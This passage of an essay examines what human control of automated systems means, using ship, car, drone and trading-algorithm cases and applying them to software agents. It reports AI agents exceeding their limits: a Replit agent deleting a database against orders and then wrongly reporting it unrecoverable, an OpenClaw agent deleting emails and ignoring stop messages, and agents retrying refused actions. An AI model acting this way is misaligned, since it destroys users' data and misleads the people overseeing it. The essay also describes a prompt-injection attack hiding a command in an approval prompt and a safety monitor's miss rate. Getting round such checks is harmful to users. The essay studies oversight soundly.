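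Much of the framework remains unsettled. Saudi Arabia proposed adding human-automation interaction to the Code, but the committee postponed the matter to the trial. Da Luz wants the trial to cover transfers of command, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override under time pressure, because failed interventions would be more informative than a count of voyages without casualties. *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that IMO expects a mandatory code by July 2030, in force from January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

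### Royal Majesty: watching the wrong instrument

In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board. Nobody was hurt. Its officers had not known that the ship was about 17 miles off course.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to the antenna cable of the satellite positioning receiver. The cable had come loose within an hour or so of departure, so the receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. Two small abbreviations on the receiver's display indicated the change. For about 34 hours, the autopilot steered by the estimates as if they were true positions.

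The officers of the watch were awake, on the bridge and regularly plotting the ship's position. They took the positions from the faulty receiver, so each check repeated the error. Comparing them with a second, independent radio positioning system on the same bridge would have exposed it. On the last evening, the second officer did not see an expected buoy but told the master he had. Lookouts reported lights and then discoloured water that did not fit the planned route.

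The officers therefore could have steered away, and they were paying attention, but the information they relied on was wrong. The NTSB blamed their overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, the cruise line's poor training, and the design of the bridge system. Sharing the blame seems right. An officer who checks a machine's output only against itself is not supervising it, but the cruise line and the manufacturer had made that mistake easy.

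### Solong: on the bridge but not looking

On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the Stena Immaculate, a tanker anchored off the Humber estuary with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The explosion killed Mark Angelo Pernia, a 38-year-old able seaman at the Solong's bow. The master, Vladimir Motin, was the only watchkeeper. The Solong was travelling at about 16 knots, and visibility in the area was between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles, according to the MAIB's interim report, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *UK reports says neither ship had lookouts despite patchy visibility*.

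A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026. The Star's *Russian captain found guilty over crew member's death in US tanker crash* (2026) reports that the prosecutor told the jury that the ship had been on course to hit the tanker for more than 30 minutes and that Motin did "absolutely nothing". Defence counsel replied that Motin had tried and failed to take the ship off autopilot. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the problem was Motin's attention or his means of control.

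The jury's verdict did not settle which it was, so the judge had to decide before sentencing. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout for roughly the last 47 minutes. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for part of that time. Motin claimed that he had pressed the wrong steering button and then misread the autopilot's sticker, a robot's head, as a smiley face meaning manual steering. Baker called the claimed confusion a lie. The top button was autopilot and the bottom one manual, and Motin had sailed with the stickers for months.

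Motin's conduct around the collision also suggested that he had not seen the tanker. He sounded no alarm. He did not order a crash stop (an emergency stop using the engine), though by his own account he still had almost two minutes to do so. For a minute after the impact, he did nothing except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overloading.

Both sides accepted that Motin was on the bridge, though witnesses aboard the tanker had wondered at the time whether anyone was. These facts are consistent, because a ship can follow the same course with an inattentive officer on the bridge as with no one there.

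Baker considered Motin's own account more blameworthy than the prosecution's, because a master who saw the tanker and sailed on at full speed would have been reckless. The sentence therefore rested on the less blameworthy version, in which he never looked. By the same reasoning, a person who read an agent's log and let a dangerous action continue could be more culpable than one who never opened the log. That may be fair in a single case, but it gives supervisors little encouragement to check the log.

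The judge, Baker, sentenced Motin to six years in prison. Motin had routinely sailed without the watch alarm that SOLAS requires, which Baker treated as evidence of complacency and arrogance. But Baker did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision, and it could not easily have done so if Motin was awake and responding to it.

The case also shows how hard it is to prove inattention. The court had video, sound from both ships' voyage recorders, expert evidence and the crew's testimony, but on the central question it still concluded only what was more likely.

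### Tempe: a supervisor whom nobody supervised

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over when necessary.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The system sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to respond.

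Vasquez had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, while a phone streamed a television show. The steering wheel and brakes worked, but there was almost no warning, so Vasquez's attention was the only safeguard left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and it gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause.

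Uber had weakened that safeguard. It had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers. The NTSB listed the company's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, whom they charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

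Experiments over nearly eighty years suggest that inattention is to be expected in this kind of job and is not a rare personal failing. If so, the outcome is harder to defend.

### What happens to people who watch machines

Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, because radar operators were missing submarines. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move in small steps round a blank clock face. Now and then it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

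Mackworth's volunteers kept watch without automation. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied what happens when a machine does most of the watching. Their 24 volunteers performed two tasks by hand on a simulated flight display while automation looked for engine faults and dealt with them. The volunteers had to catch any faults it missed. They checked the automation less when its reliability stayed constant, catching about 33% of its misses, compared with about 82% when its reliability varied.

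In a second experiment, the volunteers watched only the engine display and were good at catching the misses. The poor performance in the first experiment therefore came from combining the monitoring with other work. An employer can reduce a supervisor's other work, which probably achieves more than telling people to concentrate. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency among both experts and beginners, and found that simple practice did not overcome it.

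"Complacency" may be an unfair word for some of this. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a person who seldom checks a machine that seldom fails may be dividing their attention sensibly. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher would first have to work out how often an ideal supervisor would have checked. Courts face the same difficulty, and hindsight makes it worse because they examine only cases where checking would have helped.

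These laboratory tasks are duller than most real work and have more frequent faults, but studies of modern cars have found related problems in more realistic conditions. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-steering car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed, many with their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, so watching the road was not enough to make them intervene in time.

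Reminders help to a degree. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. Over some 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They learned to respond to them faster, so fewer warnings escalated, but many drivers continued to do other things between warnings.

Marine accident investigators have reached a similar view. In its annual report of July 2025, as quoted in Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*, the MAIB concluded that "humans do not make good monitors". It added that watchkeepers are often reluctant to use the alerts that would warn them of trouble. Pinsent Masons (2025) notes that the accidents have raised the question of whether technology could do the watchkeeper's job better. Software might be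 better at detection, but a person supervising it would be more comparable to the volunteers who caught 33% of the misses.

### One person watching several agents

Suppose the hotel company tells the assistant manager to supervise the purchasing agent from a desk. To decide whether this gives the assistant manager control, an investigator could ask the same questions about the agent as about the three accidents.

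Information comes first in practice, because an agent may report its work in its own words. If the screen shows "order placed" but not the four accounts behind it, the assistant manager is in the position of the Royal Majesty's officers. A separate source, such as the shop's confirmation emails or the company's card statement, would help where a closer reading of the agent's summary would not. The means of control are the easiest to check, since someone can press the stop button during a trial purchase. Attention is the hardest to check, because a record that the window was open, like Motin's presence on the bridge, is little evidence that anyone was paying attention.

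Supervision is even harder when the agent acts quickly. The Solong's radar had picked up the tanker more than half an hour before the collision. But a software agent can open an account and place an order in well under a minute, so a supervisor who checks every ten minutes sees only completed purchases. Supervision then becomes what Manheim and Homewood call oversight, a review of what has already happened.

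Businesses also have an obvious reason to give one person several agents. Research on robots offers a rough way to estimate how many a person can manage. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a measure called "fan-out", which in its common form is

*N = NT / IT + 1*

where *NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the person needs to attend to it. If an agent can safely run for 12 minutes and each check takes 3, one person can handle five agents. If each check takes 6 minutes, because the supervisor has to work out afresh what the agent was doing, the number falls to three.

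The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that agents never need help at the same moment and that the supervisor never rests. It also requires a known neglect time. For an agent that drafts replies for later review, that time might be hours. For one that can spend money or send emails, a single bad action could be unacceptable, so the safe neglect time may be close to zero. The number of agents per person should therefore depend on what the agents are permitted to do, because an employer who fits all their windows on one screen has not established that anyone can supervise them.

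The MASS Code treats this as a matter for advance approval. If a remote centre is approved to control one ship and its operator wants to add a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need to be reviewed. Workstations that show alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let an operator pass some to a colleague. The Code also classes any abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm. That rule would suit software well, because several agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at about the same time.

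A company could also test its supervisors directly. Airport security systems insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A hotel company could plant improper orders in its agents' work, arranged so that no real purchase follows. If the assistant manager, while watching five agents and answering the telephone, stops three of twenty planted orders, the company would struggle to argue that the assistant manager controlled the agents by watching them. A good score would be weaker evidence of control, because the test would cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought to plant, and people tend to look harder when they know they are being tested.

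## Control as the power to stop or refuse: drones and approval prompts

Under the third definition, a person controls a system if they can veto its actions, either by refusing an action before it happens or by halting it once it has begun, whether or not they are watching at the time. An assistant manager who misses most of the planted orders therefore still controls the system, because they can press the stop button.

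A veto is a power to prevent. For example, a train passenger who can pull the emergency handle can stop the train but can't send it to another city. Defining control as a veto therefore requires less of a person than defining it as physical input or supervision, and it suits machines that work alone for long periods. American drone law and the approval prompts in many software agents rely heavily on this definition.

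### Refusing, halting and undoing

A refusal takes effect before the action. The software pauses, shows a person the proposed step and does nothing until the person answers. This works only if the software pauses before the step that does the harm. Suppose the hotel's agent had asked for approval before each payment. The assistant manager would have seen four requests to buy ten kettles, each within the shop's limit, but none to open the three invented accounts, because opening an account costs nothing.

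The request must also show what the action will do. In 2025, the security firm Checkmarx demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which planted text pushed a dangerous command out of view in the approval prompt. A user who clicked "yes" had the power to refuse but did not know what they were approving. Finally, the refusal has to remain effective. Agents tend to try another way of doing the same thing after a rejection, so a person may have to refuse it several times in different forms.

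To stop an action under way, a person must notice the problem and send a command that reaches the machine. In July 2019, a 95 kg drone built by the company Alauda went out of control at a demonstration in southern England. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the pilot operated the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport, and fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses when its battery ran out. The MASS Code addresses the same kind of failure by requiring a ship's override to be independent of the navigation system.

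The machine also needs a safe state to stop in. A car can usually brake, but a drone that cuts its motors in the air falls, so drones hover, land or fly home instead. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files leaves some in the old location and some in the new one. Stopping the agent also may not stop what it has already started or scheduled, such as an email due to go out that evening.

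Undoing an action is a remedy, but whether it is possible determines how late a person can be in stopping or refusing the action. It requires a record of what the agent did and either a saved copy of the earlier state or the cooperation of the other party. The shop may agree to cancel the order for thirty kettles before it ships them but refuse afterwards. People also have to know that the remedy exists. In July 2025, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

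### The pilot who need not touch the controls

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, decided against defining a drone's controller by physical input. It originally proposed that small drones have an "operator", defined as the person who manipulates the flight controls. Several universities wanted a separate commander, and the University of North Dakota's aviation school pointed out that more than one crew member or sensor station might affect where a drone flew. The FAA replaced the operator with a "remote pilot in command", according to the official explanation reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating*.

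eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the government's online text of the resulting rule, covers most civil drones under 55 pounds. Section 107.19 combines three things in one person. Somebody must designate the pilot in command before or during the flight. That pilot is "directly responsible" for the operation and is its final authority. The pilot must also "have the ability to direct" the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. A form could satisfy the first two requirements but not the third.

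A drone's pilot in command doesn't have to hold the controller. Under section 107.12, a person with no certificate may fly the drone under direct supervision if the pilot in command can "immediately take direct control". The FAA reasoned that the person handling the controls isn't legally a pilot. The supervisor exercises the judgement expected of a pilot and could fly the drone alone. Legal control therefore belongs to the licensed supervisor who can take over, even while someone else is operating the drone.

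FAA guidance from 2016, which Rupprecht Law also reproduces, suggests three ways a pilot could take over. The pilot could have a second controller that overrides the first, stand close enough to grab the only controller, or use an automatic function that puts the drone into a safe mode, such as hovering or returning home. In the third case, "direct control" amounts to pressing a button that hands the flight to software.

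The guidance also allows drones to follow a programmed route, so a pilot can comply with Part 107 without ever steering the aircraft. The pilot must be able to change the route or altitude or order an immediate landing, but may do so through automation. Commands to climb, descend, "land now", circle or go home are acceptable if they are enough to avoid a hazard.

Other provisions of Part 107 help make the veto effective. The pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight without aids other than glasses or contact lenses, and may command only one drone at a time. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the control links work. If a second person watches the drone, the two must keep in effective communication. When these conditions are met, a command to land is likely to arrive in time, and an FAA inspector can check them. Section 107.7 allows the agency to make any test or inspection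 it needs to determine compliance, so an inspector could ask the pilot to land the drone.

Such a test would show that the command works in calm conditions when the pilot expects to use it. The rule doesn't define "immediately" in seconds. The guidance also acknowledges that a drone on a programmed route will keep flying if the control link fails, at which point the pilot can no longer override it. Section 107.19 addresses this by requiring the pilot to ensure in advance that a loss of control "for any reason" would pose no undue hazard. The pilot thus remains responsible after losing the power to intervene, and that responsibility depends on choices made before take-off about where to fly and what the drone should do on its own.

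### Authority to begin and end a flight

Aviation law has a second, older concept, "operational control", that covers people who are not at the controls. Section 1.1 of the federal aviation regulations defines it as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". An airline has operational control of a plane over the Atlantic even though nobody at its headquarters can move the rudder. Its staff can divert a flight, call it back or refuse to let it leave, and the crew carries out their orders.

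The definition refers to the *exercise* of authority, and the FAA has used that wording to look past what a contract says about who has authority. Some companies sell charter flights without the required certificate and present the flights as leases, under which the customer supposedly operates the aircraft. In its guidance on leasing, the FAA tells customers to ask who accepts the flight requests, assigns the crew, decides whether the weather is good enough and directs the maintenance. If the company does all of that, it has operational control, even if the lease says the customer does.

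Similar questions at the hotel company would shift attention from the assistant manager to the administrator, who allowed the agent to run and can switch it off for everyone. The assistant manager, however, began one task and could end it. Both had authority to initiate and terminate something, so an investigator would have to specify whether "the flight" meant one purchase or the company's whole use of the agent.

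### A drone rule without a pilot

Part 107 suits one person watching one drone, but delivery companies want to fly hundreds beyond anyone's sight. The FAA (2025) proposed a rule for such flights, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. A final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, when Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency had until 7 December to issue it. The agency had missed an earlier deadline for the proposal. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period on rights of way, so the final text may well differ from the proposal.

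The proposal would replace the pilot with an operations supervisor, who answers for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators. *Part 108 Explained*, from the drone training company Pilot Institute, quotes the FAA's reasoning that as drones become more autonomous "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* states that coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot's certificate. The fact sheet lists both posts as required for certificated operators, the higher-risk group, while Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025) describes coordinators as designated "as needed".

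The proposal would therefore divide the qualities that section 107.19 joins in one person among different parties. The supervisor is the "final authority" but, as Pilot Institute explains, does not deal directly with the aircraft. The coordinator has what the proposal calls "tactical oversight" and can intervene. Nilsson (2025) writes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that responsibility for safety moves from the individual pilot to the organisation. After a crash, an injured person would know whom to sue, but whether anybody could have prevented the crash would depend on what the coordinator was able to do.

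Many commenters on the proposal worried about people's ability to intervene. Flight coordinators would send high-level instructions through an automated system instead of flying by hand. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that industry groups thought this removed human intervention as a safety backstop and would stop operations that depend on skilled pilots. DroneUp, a drone company, opposed abolishing the remote pilot and called "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term that falls short of established safety roles.

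The objection is too strong as the groups put it, because the FAA has accepted "land now" as sufficient for small drones since 2016. A coordinator who can send that command has a veto. But the critics have a good point about failures of the automated flight system itself. A command that the faulty system must carry out may do nothing, whereas a pilot with manual controls would have something else to try.

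The number of drones a person oversees may matter more than the type of command they can give. Under the proposal, a company with a delivery permit could have up to 100 active drones. A coordinator could not oversee more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, Nilsson notes, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several at once case by case. The manufacturer would state in its manual how many drones one coordinator can handle. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, but a high number makes their product cheaper to run. A sensible regulator would want a test of an emergency in which several drones need help at once.

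An outsider investigating a Part 108 flight would have reasonable records, because companies would log the route, the altitudes and the names of the staff assigned to each flight. But the list of records in the FAA fact sheet doesn't mention the commands those staff sent. Without a record of the commands, an investigator could tell who had the power to stop the flight but not whether they tried to use it.

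### Autonomy as the absence of a veto

European law distinguishes automatic from autonomous drone flight by whether the remote pilot can intervene. Under the EU's 2018 aviation regulation, the remote pilot of a drone flying automatically monitors its course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". The 2019 drone regulation defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the drone operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene.

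A drone that takes off, flies ten kilometres, photographs a bridge and lands by itself is therefore automatic if a pilot could have interrupted the flight, and autonomous if no one could. The EU bars autonomous operations from its "open" category, where low-risk flights need no authorisation. A company that wants to fly a drone without a pilot able to interrupt the flight must use one of the stricter categories and satisfy the authorities that the drone can operate safely that way.

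The British Act defines "autonomous" by whether anyone is monitoring the car, and the MASS Code by what the ship's equipment can do without help. Only the European drone rule defines it by what a person could do to stop the drone. While the assistant manager is at lunch, a purchasing agent with a working stop button could therefore be autonomous under the British definition but not under the European one.

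The European definition classifies a flight by how the company planned it. Under guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, a flight doesn't count as autonomous if the pilot loses the ability to intervene because the link has failed or an emergency procedure has started. An inspector who sends the drone a new course and sees that it doesn't turn therefore can't conclude that the flight is autonomous, even though nobody can stop it. As a result, the classification can be wrong about whether anyone could control the drone during the minutes that matter most in an accident.

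### How much happens before a stop works

Every power to halt suffers from delay. Suppose an agent begins to do something wrong and continues at its usual pace until a person stops it. The person has to notice, then decide what to do, and the command then takes some time to work. The agent keeps acting throughout, so the number of actions it completes is its rate multiplied by the total delay:

*A = r × (n + d + c)*

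Here *A* is the number of actions completed before the stop takes effect, *r* is the number of actions per second, *n* is the time to notice, *d* is the time to decide and *c* is the time the command takes to work.

Suppose the hotel's agent is emailing past guests a discount code meant for staff. It sends one email every two seconds, so *r* is 0.5. The assistant manager notices after 20 seconds, thinks for 8, and presses a stop button that takes 2 seconds to work. The agent sends 0.5 × 30 = 15 emails before it stops.

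How much 15 actions matter depends on whether anyone can undo them. If the agent had been placing orders that customers could cancel for free within an hour, the assistant manager could have cancelled them in a few minutes. But nobody can recall the emails. The whole delay would have to be under two seconds to keep the number below one, and even that would not help someone who can see only the emails that have already been sent. When an action is irreversible, the power to halt the agent can at best prevent a second mistake, unless the person can see the agent preparing the first.

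A waiting period improves matters. Gmail, for instance, can hold an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds in case the sender changes their mind. If *h* is the length of the hold, the number of emails that actually leave is

*A = r × (n + d + c − h)*

or zero if the hold is longer than the delay. In the example, a 30-second hold would save all 15. The hold turns an irreversible action into a reversible one for a short time, which is often cheaper than making people faster.

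If the assistant manager is away for a 40-minute lunch, the agent would send 1,200 emails, and a 30-second hold would stop only the last 15. A requirement to approve the mailing beforehand would have stopped all of them, because an agent that needs permission waits when nobody answers. Courts and regulators should treat the power to halt an agent and the power to refuse it permission as different degrees of control, even though companies tend to describe both as keeping a human in the loop.

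### How long people take

Researchers have measured the human part of the delay mostly in cars. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised.

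A safety rule has to protect people who respond much more slowly than average. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26, long enough for the hotel's agent to send about 13 emails.

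Drivers also don't regain full control as soon as they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled it worse and glanced in the mirrors less often.

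People supervising software agents probably respond more slowly than these figures suggest. In most of the experiments, the car signalled that it needed help, so drivers noticed almost immediately. An agent that is making a mistake usually gives no signal, so the supervisor must spot the problem and then read back through the agent's work to understand it, whereas a driver can see the road at a glance.

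Most of the delay in stopping an agent can also come from the time the stop command takes to work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, described connecting an agent called OpenClaw to a real email inbox with an instruction to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The inbox was so large that the agent's software compressed its earlier text to make room and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue noticed quickly and sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it.

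Yue nominally had two vetoes, an approval requirement and a stop command, but both were only sentences in the agent's text. The approval requirement disappeared when the text was shortened, and the stop command competed with the task. A power to refuse is much stronger when the program around the model enforces it, because losing track of an instruction then doesn't let the model proceed. An outsider can check whether the program enforces a veto by reading the agent's settings, or by attempting a forbidden action and seeing what blocks it.

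### What users do with approval prompts

A prompt enforced by software still depends on the person who answers it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. The company took this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Critics of human oversight go further and argue that routine approval gives the person no real control.

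The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user controls the agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which five are harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those five approves 95%. Someone who refuses five at random also approves 95%, but on average lets through nearly all the harmful ones, so only the careful user is exercising control. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to measure how often each approves harmful requests, for example by planting some.

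Research on older kinds of prompt gives both sides some support. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of people installing an Android app paid attention to the list of permissions it requested. Almost every app showed such a list, and most lists were harmless. But Devdatta Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Firefox users clicked through only about a tenth of those about malicious or fraudulent sites. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on legitimate sites. People seem to learn which warnings matter, and they learn to approve when a prompt appears for every harmless command.

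Defenders of agents argue instead that experienced users exercise control by letting the agent work and stepping in when they see it going wrong, rather than checking each step in advance as beginners do. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newcomers. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.)

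The pattern is real but has less flattering explanations too. A user who has switched off the prompts can't refuse at a prompt, so some of the extra interruptions may be delayed refusals. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up, and they may set it harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, at about a third, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those interruptions show people steering the agent towards a result, but they are weak evidence of whether the same people would catch a harmful command.

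A person also has to be present to interrupt an agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people watch a screen for 45 minutes, and the vigilance experiments suggest that those who do won't watch well.

The experts' habit is still often reasonable for programming. Programmers normally keep every earlier version of their files, so an unwanted edit takes a minute to reverse, and approving each edit is mostly wasted effort. In the same study, Anthropic used its model to classify the actions of agents that other companies had built on Claude, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At the hotel agent's rate, a 30-second delay lets through 15 actions. If 0.8% of those are irreversible, about one irreversible action gets through for every eight late stops.

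That average is misleading for an agent whose whole task is irreversible. None of the hotel's 15 emails could be recalled, so the assistant manager would have been wrong to treat them like edits to a file. The criticism that people rubber-stamp prompts is fair when the prompts are frequent, similar and mostly harmless. If mistakes are easy to undo, the reply about experienced users is also fair. A company that wanted its employees' approval to be meaningful would drop the prompts for reversible steps and keep them for the few that are irreversible.

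Anthropic instead offers to automate much of the approval. In the "auto mode" it introduced in March 2026, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. That may well be better than a tired person who approves 93% of requests. But the user doesn't see the actions the second model lets through, so they can no longer refuse those actions and can only stop the agent.

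## Control as configuration: trading algorithms and agent permissions

Under the fourth definition, a person controls a system if they set in advance the goals, limits, permissions and parameters within which it acts. They do not need to touch the system, watch it or be near a stop button. In this sense, someone who sets a thermostat at bedtime controls the temperature of the house all night, and the administrator who set the hotel agent's spending cap in March still controls its spending in December.

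People who give up other kinds of control over an agent tend to rely on configuration. For example, a user who lets a second model approve the agent's actions depends on settings that someone chose beforehand.

### Limits and instructions

Some settings are limits, which software outside the model enforces regardless of the model's output. For example, the hotel company could give its agent a payment card that the bank declines for charges above £500. Other settings are instructions, which the model processes with the rest of its input and might not follow, such as "never spend more than £500" in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every task.

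A £500 limit written in the agent's instructions usually produces the same result as one enforced by the bank, because current models follow most instructions. If an examiner asks the agent to spend £501 and it declines, the model may have followed the instruction that time, so the refusal doesn't show that the bank enforces the limit. To find out, the examiner has to bypass the model by charging £501 to the card directly and seeing whether the bank refuses.

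Limits have weaknesses too. A cap of £500 per purchase still permits ten purchases of £500. Limits also work only for things a program can check, so a company can cap the number of kettles an agent buys but can't express "don't deceive the shop" as a numerical limit.

Anthropic's auto mode falls between a limit and an instruction. The surrounding software blocks whatever a second model classifies as dangerous, but that model can be wrong.

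### Why trading law regulates the settings

In financial markets, configuration is almost the only way to control a trading algorithm. If an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second and a person takes ten seconds to stop it, it will already have sent 10,000 orders. Nobody could approve each order individually, so regulators concentrate on what firms set up beforehand.

Approval would not change the legal position much in any case. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines individual parameters of an order, such as timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Some firms argue that the definition does not cover their trading because a trader authorises each order. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority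 (ESMA), rejects this argument because the computer has still determined the parameters. An assistant manager who clicks "approve" on a purchase the agent has put together is in a similar position to the trader.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that can send orders straight to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these firms to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders outside set price or size parameters, and apparent duplicates.

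These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", which applies to the limits on orders but not to the orders themselves. A hedge fund may choose every trade it sends through a broker's connection, even if the broker knows nothing of its strategy, but only the broker may set the size above which the system rejects an order.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted Rule 15c3-5, allows limited exceptions. A broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the person behind the trades better. The first broker may not hand over the financial limits, and it keeps overall responsibility. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may also use another company's risk software if it investigates the product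 properly and retains exclusive control.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that failed this requirement by letting a trading venue set their financial thresholds unilaterally. An inspector can check for this problem by asking who can change a threshold and watching that person do it, which makes "exclusive control" one of the more testable phrases in the law of automated systems.

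### European rules from testing to the kill function

European law regulates more of an algorithm's life cycle. Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms to have effective risk controls, including trading limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets the detailed standards.

Before a firm deploys an algorithm that executes orders, it must test the algorithm away from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. The firm must also set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. For each material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

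Further limits apply while the algorithm runs. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for the industry, lists two of them: price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set prices, and maximum order values. Article 15 also requires a throttle that automatically switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

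Finally, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision should be enough to withdraw everything, though a firm with several trading systems doesn't need one physical button. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

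In EU transaction reports, due by the end of the next working day, a firm must tell its regulator which person or algorithm within the firm made the investment decision and which was responsible for executing it. The report identifies each algorithm by its own code. If a person and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. The code lets a regulator look up the algorithm's settings, its change records and the person who approved it, but entering the code doesn't make the algorithm liable.

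Since January 2017, FINRA has required the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a share-trading algorithm to register as securities traders and pass an examination. The same rule applies to those who supervise or direct that work from day to day. A junior programmer who codes to somebody else's specification does not have to register. Developers at a vendor that sells a finished algorithm are also exempt, but somebody at the firm that runs it must register. FINRA wanted every firm to have at least one registered person who understood both the trading strategy and its technical implementation.

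### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

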